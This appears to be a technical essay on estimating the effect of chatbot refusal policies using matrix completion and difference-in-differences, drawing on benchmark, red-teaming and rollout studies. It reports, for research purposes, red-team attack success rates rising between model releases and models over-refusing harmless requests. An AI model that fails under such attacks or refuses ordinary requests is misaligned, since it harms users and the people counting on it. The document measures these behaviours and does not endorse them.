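BenchPress gives each model and each benchmark its own level and fits the rest with a rank-2 matrix, using what amounts to a nuclear norm penalty. Its median error on hidden scores is 4.6 points out of 100. The data may not allow a much smaller error, since running the same benchmark with different testing software can move a score by more than 5 points. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because a few large errors would dominate an average. The effect on the treated is an average, so a developer estimating it couldn't ignore those errors.

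They also predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because each known score counts as an error of zero.

Prediction error is higher for benchmarks with widely spread scores, few scored models or no closely correlated benchmark. It is also higher for weaker models, for models that don't reason step by step before answering, and for models with few known scores or no close match among the other models. Error varies by a factor of about 40 across models. Predictions for the newest third of the models were worse when BenchPress learned from the oldest third than when it learned from the middle third. Zeng and Papailiopoulos call rank 2 a property of the current data, not a guarantee about future releases.

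The published scores are not a random sample of the cells, because popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented. The hidden scores in the main test were scattered among the known ones, so the median error of 4.6 points is weak evidence of how accurately a solid block of missing scores could be filled in.

A second capability table comes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) uses 81,150 of these votes, covering 30 models and 10 task categories, to estimate each model's strength in each category. Strengths are defined so that the chance of one model beating another depends on the difference between their strengths. The three largest singular values of the 30-by-10 table of strengths account for about 95% of the sum of its squared entries.

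The remaining 5% corresponds to a leftover of $\sqrt{0.05}$, or 22%, of the size of a typical entry. Some of this leftover is noise in the votes, but any real patterns in it would matter in a rollout. In Capponi and Stojnic's simulations of a missing block, the errors were two to four times the size of the weak patterns.

Assuming low rank still helped on these data. Li and colleagues repeatedly sampled a fifth of the votes and estimated Gemini 2.5 Pro's strength in mathematics from each sample. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.199 with a separate analysis of each category and 0.151 with their best low-rank estimator. They mention time as another possible dimension of such a table, but their Arena data don't include it.

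### Safety scores

BenchPress provides little evidence about safety. Its 133 benchmarks include one general safety suite, and that suite is among the five benchmarks that depend least on the main factor, which tracks overall capability.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the students are AI models, and the probability that model $m$ gives the desired response to prompt $j$ is

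$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. The researchers fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, so every model got eight abilities. They then looked for shared factors in the table of 134 models (those with complete data) by eight abilities.

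One factor explains 47% of the variance, two explain 69%, and three explain 77%. The three factors are:

- **Refusal strictness.** Models that refuse more of the harmful requests in three benchmarks also refuse more of the harmless requests in a fourth, OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering them.
- **Truthfulness.** This covers TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, which is meant to test refusal of harmful requests.
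- **Contextual harm.** This covers AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and a benchmark of health questions.

Some criteria support three factors and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues firmly conclude only that there are at least two. Even three factors leave 23% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to a typical residual of about half a standard deviation in a model's ability on a benchmark. Some of this is measurement error. In the capability tables, two factors explained over 90% of the variance, though the comparison is rough because the methods differ.

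Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that safety has one main dimension. A model that refuses requests about weapons, for example, will usually refuse requests about theft too. They ran 61 configurations of models from five families on MultiJail, a benchmark of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages and 18 categories of harm, and collected ten responses per prompt. The largest eigenvalue (a measure of how much variance a factor explains) was 7.37 times the second largest, and they required a ratio above 3 to treat the data as one-dimensional.

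On another benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. Noise may be part of the reason, since they collected one response per prompt there. In their simulations of data with a single true factor, that factor explained 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. The 61 configurations also include the same models at different sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, so many rows of the table are near copies and the table provides less evidence than 61 independent systems would.

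### Why one study finds one factor and another finds several

The two results are compatible because the tables have different columns. Every column in MultiJail is a harmful prompt, and refusing is always a safe response, so a model's general readiness to refuse affects every column. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fit a single ability within each benchmark. Their additional factors appear only when they compare benchmarks that reward different behavior.

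A strict model does well on harmful requests and badly on harmless ones, so a single factor with loadings of opposite signs describes both. Adding harmless requests therefore doesn't by itself create a new factor. Adding truthfulness does, because it has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).

A panel with a single outcome, such as the rate of harmful answers, resembles a single benchmark. This is encouraging for the developer, but the panel may still need more than one factor. AdvBench and HarmBench both test refusal of harmful requests, yet they belong to different factors, which have a correlation of 0.65. If the mix of requests shifted toward the AdvBench kind in some weeks and the HarmBench kind in others, the panel would need both factors.

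Language could have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models. Grok's failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. A holiday that moved traffic from English to Swahili could therefore lower the harmful-answer rate of a Grok deployment and raise that of a GPT deployment. Matrix completion could in principle represent this as one factor with opposite loadings, but difference-in-differences could not.

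### From tests to weeks

In all of these tables the columns are tests, and a rollout has weeks instead. Low rank carries over from tests to weeks if the deployments themselves stay the same. Suppose deployment $i$ has a fixed set of traits $\theta_{ik}$, such as refusal strictness, and the requests in week $t$ put a weight $w_{tk}$ on each trait. Then

$$L_{it}=\sum_k \theta_{ik}\,w_{tk}$$

and the panel has at most as many factors as there are traits. Each week works like another test of the same systems.

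Deployments don't stay the same, because developers update the models behind them. Suppose an update changes the harmful-answer rate by the same amount everywhere but reaches each deployment in a different week. For three deployments over three weeks, with a 1 in every cell where the update is in place, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has full rank, 3. If 50 deployments each update in a different week, the rank is 50, even though a single update causes all of the variation.

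Such a table can still look low-rank. In the 50-by-50 version, the first three singular values account for 93% of the squared size, nearly the same as in the Arena data. The remainder in each cell is typically 0.18 times the update's effect. If the update changes the rate by 5 harmful answers per 1,000, the remainder is about 0.9 per 1,000, almost as large as the policy's true effect in the original jailbreak example. The percentage of squared size wouldn't reveal this problem, but including each deployment's model version as a known characteristic would avoid much of it.

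### Updates that move safety in different directions

Real updates don't change every system by the same amount, or even in the same direction. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to eight model releases, an older and a newer one from each of four families. Professional red teamers, whose job is to make models misbehave, wrote the prompts, and human raters judged the answers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the direction in which outright refusals moved:

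| Family | Older release | Newer release | Change in points | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (4o to 5) | 19% | 27% | +8 | Fell |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 to 4.5) | 9% | 19% | +10 | Fell |
| Pixtral (12B to Large) | 62% | 55% | −7 | Fell slightly |
| Qwen (VL Plus to Omni) | 39% | 34% | −5 | Rose |

The first round used 17 raters and the second used 12, and a stricter group could have changed the results. But if one group had simply been stricter, all four success rates would probably have moved in the same direction.

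These figures allow a crude placebo test of difference-in-differences. Suppose Claude had adopted an imaginary policy between the two releases, with the other three families as controls. The controls' attack success rates fell by 1.3 points on average while Claude's rose by 10, so the method would estimate an 11-point increase from a policy that had no effect. Treating each of the other families as the adopter gives errors between 9 and 11 points.

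The same figures are consistent with low rank, because one factor with positive loadings for GPT and Claude and negative loadings for Pixtral and Qwen would reproduce all four changes. Any table with two columns has rank at most 2, so Ford and colleagues would need several more releases per family to test whether a few factors are enough.

### The same model on the web and through an API

Ford and colleagues reached the models through APIs, the interfaces that let other software send requests to a model. The public website for the same model is a different deployment, and it can refuse the same request at a very different rate. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web but gave a rating of 25 in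 all 20 runs through the API. The request was to rate a pseudoscientific claim, which isn't dangerous, so the result doesn't show how the two interfaces would handle harmful prompts.

The gap between API and web ratings has no consistent direction. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's average rating was 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. In an earlier round, GPT-4.1's was 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web. A developer therefore can't correct API results by adding a fixed amount.

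A constant gap would do no harm in a panel, because each deployment has its own level. A gap that changes over time is more serious, and Scarso and colleagues recorded one for Grok 4:

| | Late October to early November 2025 | About one to two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| API | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Web | 33.2 | 71.0 |

xAI had announced no new version. During the same period, Elon Musk reposted a message about a change to Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. If a team had introduced some other policy on the website that week and used the API as its control, it would have concluded that the policy raised the average rating by 38 points.

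Intermediaries can also introduce differences. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, after its results differed from those of the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected all their responses through OpenRouter and found that one model's TruthfulQA results differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions, compared with the 2.0% expected from their resampling test. That comparison may overstate the change, since the typical model's results differed on 25% of these questions across repeated collections.

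These cases limit how much a developer can infer from benchmark tables. A table with one row per model, mostly filled in through APIs, leaves out the system prompts and filters that distinguish deployments, and a safety policy usually works through those prompts and filters.

### An attack that appears only after the rollout

Grok's web change would have been especially hard to handle because no earlier data showed anything like it. The small panel from the discussion of missing blocks makes the difficulty exact. Add a second control deployment that matches the first until week 3, when a new attack hits it:

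| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Control 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Treated deployment | 3 | 6 | $x$ (missing) |

As before, the treated deployment adopts the policy just before week 3 and then records 5 harmful answers per 1,000. The table contains two factors. The old one has the values 1, 2 and 3 over the three weeks, with loadings of 2 for each control and 3 for the treated deployment. The new attack has the values 0, 0 and 1. Its loading is 0 for control 1, 3 for control 2, and an unknown number $u$ for the treated deployment. The missing outcome is therefore

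$$x = 3\times 3 + u\times 1 = 9+u$$

If the attack doesn't work on the treated deployment, then $u=0$, the untreated outcome is 9, and the policy's effect is $5-9=-4$. If the attack works as well as it does on control 2, then $u=3$, the untreated outcome is 12, and the effect is $5-12=-7$. Both completed tables have rank 2 and match every observed untreated outcome exactly.

Weeks 1 and 2 don't determine $u$, because the new factor is zero in both and any value of $u$ gives the same outcomes, 3 and 6. A hundred earlier weeks wouldn't help either if the attack didn't exist then. More controls would show how often the attack works on other deployments, but not whether it works on this one. The block identity doesn't apply, because the controls' early outcomes have rank 1 and the whole table has rank 2.

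An estimator will still return a number. The block formula $\mathbf{C}\mathbf{A}^{+}\mathbf{B}$ gives each control a weight of 0.75 and fills in $0.75\times 6+0.75\times 9=11.25$, for an effect of $-6.25$. It weights the two controls equally because they looked identical before the rollout, but that similarity is no evidence of how much the attack affects the treated deployment. Difference-in-differences fills in 9, which happens to be the correct value for a deployment that the attack doesn't affect.

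The policy helps in either case here, so only the size of its effect is uncertain. If the treated deployment had recorded 10 instead of 5, the effect would be $+1$ with $u=0$ and $-2$ with $u=3$, and the developer couldn't tell whether the policy helped or did harm.

Earlier weeks can predict the effect of a new attack if it exploits an old weakness, so that the deployments most vulnerable to earlier jailbreaks are also the most vulnerable to the new one, in the same proportions. The new attack then requires no loadings of its own. The MultiJail result gives some reason to expect this pattern, since models that resist one kind of harmful request tend to resist the others. But in BenchPress, the error rose when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the benchmarks most closely correlated with the one they were predicting. A week with a truly new attack would likewise have no closely correlated weeks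 to predict it from.

In the small panel, old weaknesses don't determine exposure to the new attack, because the two controls had identical histories but only one was hit. The developer would have to find $u$ outside the panel, for example by running the attack against a private copy of the treated deployment that still has the old policy.

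## Which deployments get the policy, and when

A developer chooses which deployments adopt the policy and when, although it can't stop new attacks from appearing after a rollout. Those choices determine how much an analyst can learn about the missing cells from the rest of the table. Switching the policy on everywhere on the same day is the simplest plan, but it leaves no deployments without the policy to compare with after that day.

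### A policy that reaches every deployment at once

Suppose all 50 deployments adopt the refusal policy after week 40, and the average rate falls from 10 harmful answers per 1,000 conversations to 7. The last ten columns of the table of untreated outcomes are empty. The policy may have prevented 3 harmful answers per 1,000 conversations. But if a model update in the same week lowered the rate by 5, the policy raised it by 2.

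No low-rank method can distinguish these two cases. In the factor model, an untreated outcome in week 45 is the deployment's loadings times the factor values for week 45. The first forty weeks help estimate the loadings, but estimating the factor values for week 45 requires an untreated outcome from that week, and there isn't one.

The estimator of Athey and colleagues would still return a number. The shift $\beta_t$ for week 45 appears in none of the squared errors, so the data do not constrain it, and the penalty sets that week's column of $\mathbf{L}$ to zero. If the software leaves the unconstrained shifts at zero, the estimate for each missing cell is the deployment's average rate before the rollout. The estimated effect is then −3, the same as in a before-and-after comparison.

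An analyst could instead forecast the last ten weeks from the first forty. A forecast uses the order of the weeks, which the basic estimator ignores, and it may work well for a steady trend or a school holiday. But it can't account for a model update or a new jailbreak in week 41, and those are the changes whose effects the developer most needs to separate from the policy's.

A staggered rollout has the same problem from the day the last deployment adopts the policy. There are no controls after that date, so the analyst should end the panel there.

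### How large a panel the error bound needs

Athey and colleagues prove a bound on the error of matrix completion when adoption is permanent. In their setup, each deployment draws its adoption date at random from its own probability distribution, independently of the others. Let $p_c$ be the smallest probability, over all deployments, of staying untreated through the last week. With $N$ deployments, $T$ weeks and a table of rank $R$, the root-mean-square error over the whole table is at most

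$$\frac{C\sqrt{\log(N+T)}}{p_c}\;\max\left\{\frac{L_{\max}}{\sqrt N},\;\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac RT},\;\; \sigma\log(N+T)\sqrt{\frac RN}\right\}$$

with probability above $1-2/(N+T)^2$. Here $L_{\max}$ is a limit on the size of any entry, $\sigma$ measures the noise, and $C$ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem covers a version of the estimator without separate levels and weekly shifts, and a formula sets the penalty in place of cross-validation.

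For a fixed rank, the bound goes to zero as the panel grows if $p_c$ is much larger than

$$\frac{\log^{1.5}(N+T)}{\sqrt{\min(N,T)}}$$

With any constant in front set to 1, this threshold is:

| Deployments and weeks | Threshold for $p_c$ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 |

With 50 deployments and 50 weeks, the condition requires a probability above 1, so no rollout can meet it. The threshold falls below 1 at about 230 deployments and 230 weeks. Collecting 1,000 weeks of data would take 19 years.

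The bound isn't useful at this size either. With a rank of 5, a noise level of 2.2 harmful answers per 1,000, $p_c=0.8$ and $C=1$, it comes to about 8.6 per 1,000. The rates are around 10 per 1,000, so an analyst who wrote 10 in every cell would probably have an error well below the bound.

Matrix completion may still work on 50 deployments, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be far below it. The cigarette panel has 38 states and 31 years, which puts its threshold at about 1.6, yet matrix completion had the lowest error there under staggered adoption. But with 50 deployments the bound is empty, so a developer has no theoretical guarantee and has to rely on placebo tests. Ben-Michael and Feller (2026), in *Discussion of "Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random"*, say much the same about studies of US state laws, which typically have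 about 50 states and 50 years.

Even a small bound could still allow large errors in the 100 cells the developer cares about, because it covers the average error over all 2,500 cells. If all the error were in those 100 cells, their root-mean-square error would be five times that of the whole table. Mehrotra, Vu and colleagues (2026) object to the bound on similar grounds in *Improved Guarantees for Heterogeneous Treatment-Effect Estimation via Matrix Completion*, since one badly estimated row hardly changes the average.

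The definition of $p_c$ causes more trouble for a safety team. Because $p_c$ is a minimum, a single deployment that was certain to get the policy makes it zero and the bound infinite. A developer that deliberately starts with its ten most exposed chatbots has ten such deployments. The bound uses the minimum to cover tables in which one row has a pattern of its own. Athey and colleagues expect that the average probability, which is 0.8 in the running example, could replace the minimum if no entry is much larger than the rest.

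### Choosing by risk and choosing by bad luck

Under the theorem, the adoption dates can depend on $\mathbf{L}$, the systematic part of the untreated outcomes, including its future values. A developer may therefore give the policy first to chatbots that respond strongly to jailbreaks, or bring a date forward because a jailbreak is spreading. The dates must not depend on the noise, which consists of shocks to a single deployment in a single week.

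Safety teams can easily break this rule. Suppose the policy has no effect, all 50 deployments have a true rate of 10 harmful answers per 1,000, and each weekly rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.2. After week 40, the developer gives the policy to the ten deployments with the highest rates that week. By chance alone, those ten average about 13 and the other forty about 9.2. In week 41, both groups return to about 10. A difference-in-differences estimate from those two weeks would wrongly indicate that the policy prevented 3.8 harmful answers per 1,000.

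A longer history reduces the error. If the analyst uses all forty earlier weeks, the error falls from 3.8 to about 0.1, because the spike affects only one of those weeks. With four earlier weeks, it would be about 0.9. Matrix completion gives the same answers here if cross-validation sets $\mathbf{L}$ to zero, as it should when there are no shared patterns.

In this example, choosing the ten deployments by their average over all forty weeks makes the error larger, at about 0.6, because every week the analyst uses contains some of the bad luck that led to the choice. Real deployments differ in lasting risk, so a forty-week average would mostly reflect that risk, and the error would be smaller.

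If the decision to apply the policy relied on a few known weeks, a simple remedy is to leave those weeks out of the fit. The remaining weeks are not affected by the selection if shocks are independent from week to week. The developer has to write down the decision rule at the time, because nobody can reconstruct it from the rates.

Lasting shocks are harder to handle. Suppose a team makes a faulty edit to a chatbot's system prompt in week 39, the developer responds with the new policy after week 40, and the team reverses the edit in week 44. The untreated rate would have stayed high for the first three weeks of the policy, but no other deployment shows this rise, so the estimate of that rate is too low and the policy looks less effective than it is. This bias is in the opposite direction from the bias after a one-week spike.

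### Methods for a policy that stays in force

Several newer methods drop the requirement that every deployment has some chance of staying untreated. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Matrix Completion*, propose one called synthetic nearest neighbours. Ordinary nearest-neighbour methods fill a gap by copying from similar rows. They fail even in a rank-one table if every row is a different multiple of the same pattern, because no two rows are then close. The synthetic version builds a neighbour out of several rows. For a treated deployment in week 45, it works as follows:

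1. Find the deployments that are still untreated in week 45.
2. Find the weeks in which those deployments and the treated one were all untreated.
3. Over those weeks, find weights on the untreated deployments that reproduce the treated one, after dropping the weak layers of their table.
4. Apply the weights to the untreated deployments' outcomes in week 45.

In a block pattern, this is the formula $\mathbf{C}\mathbf{A}^{+}\mathbf{B}$ with the small singular values removed. In a staggered pattern, the set of comparisons changes from cell to cell. Suppose that five of 50 deployments adopt after week 30 and another five after week 40. To fill in week 35 for an early adopter, the method can use 45 deployments and 30 weeks. To fill in week 45 for the same deployment, it can use only 40 deployments and the same 30 weeks.

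Agarwal and colleagues allow adoption to depend on the factors in any way, even if some deployments are certain to adopt, but they assume that the treated deployment's loadings are a weighted sum of the loadings in any large enough group of controls. This assumption fails for a chatbot with a weakness that no control shares. In their simulation of film ratings, Soft-Impute recovered the distribution of ratings well when 35% were missing at random, but was clearly biased when users' tastes affected which ratings were missing. Synthetic nearest neighbours recovered the distribution in both cases.

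The guarantee applies to each cell separately. Mehrotra and colleagues calculate that bringing the error down to 0.1 could take more than $e^{100}$ rows if the policy switches on and off at random in every cell. The guarantee depends on the size of the blocks in which every cell is untreated, and a random pattern contains only tiny ones. A permanent rollout leaves an untreated block of 40 deployments by 40 weeks, so this objection is much weaker there.

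*Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random* (Choi and Yuan, 2023) keeps the nuclear norm but fills in the missing cells in small groups. As Ben-Michael and Feller describe the method, the analyst picks a single post-rollout week and a group of deployments that adopted on the same date. The analyst then builds a table with rows for that group and every deployment still untreated in the chosen week, and columns for the weeks before the group adopted plus the chosen week. The analyst completes this table, repeats the process for other groups and weeks, and averages the results.

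With groups of one, the running example becomes 100 separate tables of 41 deployments by 41 weeks, each missing one cell. The missing share falls from 4% to 0.06%. The key condition is that treated cells are few compared with control cells. Splitting the table doesn't create controls, so the method has none to use after a universal launch.

### Using the treated outcomes as well

All of these estimators discard the rates recorded under the policy until the final subtraction. Farias, Li and Peng (2021), in *Learning Treatment Effects in Panels with General Intervention Patterns*, include them in the fit. Let $\mathbf{Z}$ be a table with a 1 in every cell where the policy applies and a 0 elsewhere. Their first step is

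$$\min_{\mathbf{L},\,\tau}\;\tfrac12\,\|\mathbf{Y}-\mathbf{L}-\tau\mathbf{Z}\|_F^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{L}\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries over the whole table. The penalty shrinks $\mathbf{L}$, and $\tau$ absorbs some of what $\mathbf{L}$ loses. The size of one part of this error depends only on quantities that the analyst can compute from the fit, so the second step subtracts it.

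The method needs $\mathbf{Z}$ to differ from the patterns in $\mathbf{L}$. Suppose the ten consumer chatbots follow one pattern over time and the forty other products follow another, so the untreated table has rank 2. If all ten chatbots adopt the policy and their rates are 3 lower from week 41, only the first pattern changes, and the table still has rank 2. The low-rank assumption therefore can't distinguish an effect of the policy from a change in the chatbots' own pattern. If five of the ten wait, the five that adopted follow a third pattern, and the table's rank rises to 3.

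Farias and colleagues state this requirement in terms of the part of $\mathbf{Z}$ that can't be built from the patterns in $\mathbf{L}$, and prove that it is nearly the weakest possible. A version that is easier to check limits the number of treated cells in any row plus the number in any column. For $n$ deployments over $n$ weeks, with rank $r$ and coherence $\mu$, the limit is slightly below $n/(r^2\mu)$. In the running example the sum is 10 + 10 = 20, and at rank 1 with the lowest coherence the limit is just under 50, so the example passes. At rank 5 the limit is below 2, which rules out even one treated cell. The easier version is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when the sum is over the limit.

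In their tests, they added artificial effects to real data and measured the average error as a share of the true effect:

| Data and adoption | Farias and colleagues | Synthetic difference-in-differences | Matrix completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, simultaneous | 15% | 23% | 27% |
| Cigarettes, staggered | 10% | 16% | 15% |
| Weekly sales, triggered by low sales | 2% | Not applicable | 13% |

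The last row is the closest to a policy that follows a spike in harm. It covers 167 products over 147 weeks, and a product went on promotion whenever its sales hit their lowest point in 5 to 25 weeks. The paper's text gives different errors for this test, 5.3% and 27.6%, but in both sets of figures matrix completion's error is at least five times as large.

Another test used real promotions at 571 drug stores, where nobody knows the true effect. Matrix completion estimated that promotions lowered daily sales by 49, while the new method estimated that promotions raised daily sales by 118. An increase is much more plausible.

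Including the treated outcomes has a drawback, because the fit uses a single $\tau$ for every treated cell. Some variation in the effect does no harm. In the cigarette tests, the effect varied between states with a standard deviation as large as its mean, but stayed constant over time within each state. A refusal policy's effect could easily vary over time. If the policy prevents half of all harmful answers, for example, its effect rises and falls with the number of jailbreaks. Farias and colleagues warn that including the treated outcomes may make the estimate worse if the effect varies as much as the untreated outcomes do.

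### Methods for a policy that switches on and off

Some safety policies don't have to be permanent. A developer could draw lots each week to decide which deployments run the stricter refusal rule, with higher odds for riskier products. Abadie, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Inference in Causal Latent Factor Models*, study data of this kind. They apply matrix completion to the outcomes and also to the table of zeros and ones that records who was treated. The second application estimates $p_{it}$, the probability that deployment $i$ has the policy in week $t$. They then correct each estimated untreated outcome $\hat Y_{it}(0)$:

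$$\hat Y_{it}(0)+\frac{(1-Z_{it})\,\big(Y_{it}-\hat Y_{it}(0)\big)}{1-\hat p_{it}}$$

For example, suppose five deployments each have a true untreated rate of 12 and an 80% chance of getting the policy, and four get it. Matrix completion estimates an untreated rate of 10 for all five. The one untreated deployment records 12, so the error is 2. Dividing this by 0.2, the chance of not getting the policy, gives a correction of 10. Averaged over the five deployments, the correction is 2, which raises the average estimate from 10 to 12.

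The main part of the remaining error is at most proportional to the product of the errors in the estimated outcomes and the estimated probabilities. The combined estimate therefore approaches the truth if either set of estimates does, which is what "doubly robust" means. When both errors shrink as deployments are added, their product shrinks faster. For example, if each error shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of deployments, halving it takes 16 times as many deployments, but halving the error of the combined estimate takes only four times as many.

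In the weeks of interest, every deployment must have a real chance of having the policy and a real chance of not having it. The random part of adoption must also be independent between some sets of weeks. Permanent adoption breaks the second condition, because a deployment that has the policy in week 41 is certain to have it in week 45. A developer that picks deployments by risk breaks the first condition. Abadie and colleagues contrast their setting with staggered adoption, which gives other matrix completion methods the large blocks they need.

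In May 2026, Mehrotra and colleagues went further and gave a guarantee for the effect on each unit. This would tell a developer whether the policy works on its coding assistant as well as on average. Their method fills the unobserved cells with zeros, divides each row by the share of its cells that are observed, and keeps only the strongest layers. It does this once for the treated outcomes and once for the untreated ones, then subtracts. For $n$ units over $m$ periods, the error in a unit's row of effects is on the order of

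$$\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{n}{m^2}}$$

times logarithmic factors. For 50 deployments over 50 weeks, the square root is 0.2. The full theorem multiplies it by $\log^4(n+m)$, which is about 450, so this guarantee is also empty at the size of the running example.

The assumptions are also strict, because an independent random draw must decide the treatment in each cell. The probabilities can be unknown and unequal, but Mehrotra and colleagues leave assignment that depends on earlier outcomes as an open problem.

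The motivating example is HeartSteps, a trial with 44 people and 210 decision points each. At each point, a phone app randomly sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to stand up, or nothing. The average effect on step counts was not statistically significant. But walking suggestions more than doubled the step count at first, before their effect faded over six weeks. Suggestions to stand up had no detectable effect. A refusal policy that users gradually learn to get around could produce a similarly misleading average.

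### Staggered release and randomised holdouts

A developer that hasn't yet launched its policy can avoid many of these problems by deliberately keeping some deployments as controls. The most reliable way is a randomised holdout, which withholds the policy from randomly chosen deployments for a fixed period. Random selection makes adoption independent of both the loadings and the noise. Averaged over repeated draws, the difference between the two groups then equals the policy's average effect even if the table isn't low rank, and matrix completion only has to correct for chance differences between the groups.

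In the jailbreak example, the developer could choose five of the ten consumer chatbots at random to adopt the policy and hold back the other five. Both groups respond equally to the jailbreak, so even difference-in-differences gives the true effect of −1. Comparing all ten with forty products that were less exposed gave −3. The smaller comparison is noisier but avoids that bias.

The holdout allows harm that the policy would have prevented. Five chatbots with 2,000 conversations each per week have 100,000 conversations in ten weeks. If the policy prevents one harmful answer per 1,000 conversations, holding them back allows about 100 harmful answers. A developer might accept this for rude replies but not for instructions on making weapons.

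Staggered release limits the delay, because every deployment eventually gets the policy. Suppose the developer splits the 50 deployments at random into five waves of ten and releases the policy to one wave every two weeks:

| Weeks | Treated deployments | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 41–42 | 10 | 40 |
| 43–44 | 20 | 30 |
| 45–46 | 30 | 20 |
| 47–48 | 40 | 10 |
| 49–50 | 50 | 0 |

The last two weeks have no controls, so they can't contribute to the estimate. If the panel ends at week 48, each deployment has a 0.2 probability of still being untreated. The error bound of Athey and colleagues divides by that probability, so it is four times as large as it would be with a probability of 0.8. The panel also has no data on how the policy works after more than eight weeks, which matters if users need time to find a way around it. Delaying the last wave further would help with both problems.

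The order of the waves should also be random, at least among products of the same kind. If the riskiest products always get the policy first, the estimate for later weeks comes from comparing high-risk deployments with the safest ones, so it again depends on the factor model.

### The Change.org writing tool

Change.org, a petition website, created a control group by giving petition writers in Australia full access to an AI feature eleven weeks after those in the United States, Britain and Canada, who got it on 2 October 2023. The feature drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. It isn't a safety policy, but its staggered rollout has the structure needed to estimate an effect. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions and used difference-in-differences, with Australia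 as the control.

| Outcome | Level before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 110 | +54 |
| Median reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 |
| Average similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | About a third | −2.5 points (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3) |

Access to the tool made petitions longer, more complex and more alike, but there is no evidence that it won them more support. Corpus and colleagues estimate that writers with access used the tool for more than half of their petitions, but not all, so the effect of using it may be larger than the effect of having access.

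The Australian delay mattered because people everywhere were starting to use ChatGPT and similar products in 2023. If Change.org had launched in all four countries on the same day, nobody could have separated the effect of its tool from that trend. With Australia as a control, the comparison only requires that outside AI use grew at a similar rate in the four countries. Corpus and colleagues found similar levels of detected AI use before the launch.

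The researchers also had to discard the 26 weeks of data before the full launch, because Change.org was testing the tool on some users and experimenting with different prompts, and they didn't know who had access. A developer that records who has access could use those weeks, and a random split of users within one country would have made a better control than another country.

The same control didn't work for every outcome. Before the launch, the number of people writing petitions had followed different trends in Australia and the other countries, so Corpus and colleagues couldn't use difference-in-differences for it. They instead used a time-series forecast based on earlier trends, seasons and data from untreated countries, and found no clear effect on participation. A developer could likewise find that a group of deployments is a good control for harmful answers but a poor one for user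 numbers.

A comparison of people who wrote two petitions supports the main result. Their second petitions were 39% longer than their first if they gained access to the tool in between, and about 6% longer if they had no access either time. Second petitions attracted fewer comments, with or without the tool. Corpus and colleagues attribute this decline to regression to the mean, which also makes a policy look good when it follows a chance spike.

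The comparison's weakest point is its reliance on one control country, Australia, which held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, in the second week of the comparison. If the referendum drew more comments to Australian petitions, the tool would look worse than it was. The referendum is unlikely to explain a 54-word change in length that lasted for eleven weeks, but it could matter for an effect as small and uncertain as −2.5 points. Repeating the analysis with a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India gave consistent results, although New Zealand held a general election on the same day as the referendum.

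## When the policy changes the measurements or affects other deployments

The estimators so far rely on the assumptions that the recorded rates are accurate and that the policy does not affect the control deployments. A refusal policy can violate both. It changes the style of the answers that a detector grades, and it may send some users to other deployments. Both problems remain even if the developer chooses the adopting deployments at random or an estimator fills in every missing cell exactly.

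### A detector that misses more after the rollout

Suppose every deployment gives 10 harmful answers per 1,000 conversations with or without the policy. Without the policy, an automatic detector finds 90% of the harmful answers, so it records 9. Under the policy, harmful details tend to sit inside longer and more cautious answers, and the detector finds only half of the harmful answers, so it records 5. If matrix completion correctly fills in the missing no-policy rates as 9, the resulting estimate is that the policy prevented 4 harmful answers per 1,000, when it prevented none.

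In general, if the detector finds a share $d_0$ of harmful answers without the policy and $d_1$ with it, the developer estimates

$$d_1\,Y_{it}(1)-d_0\,Y_{it}(0)$$

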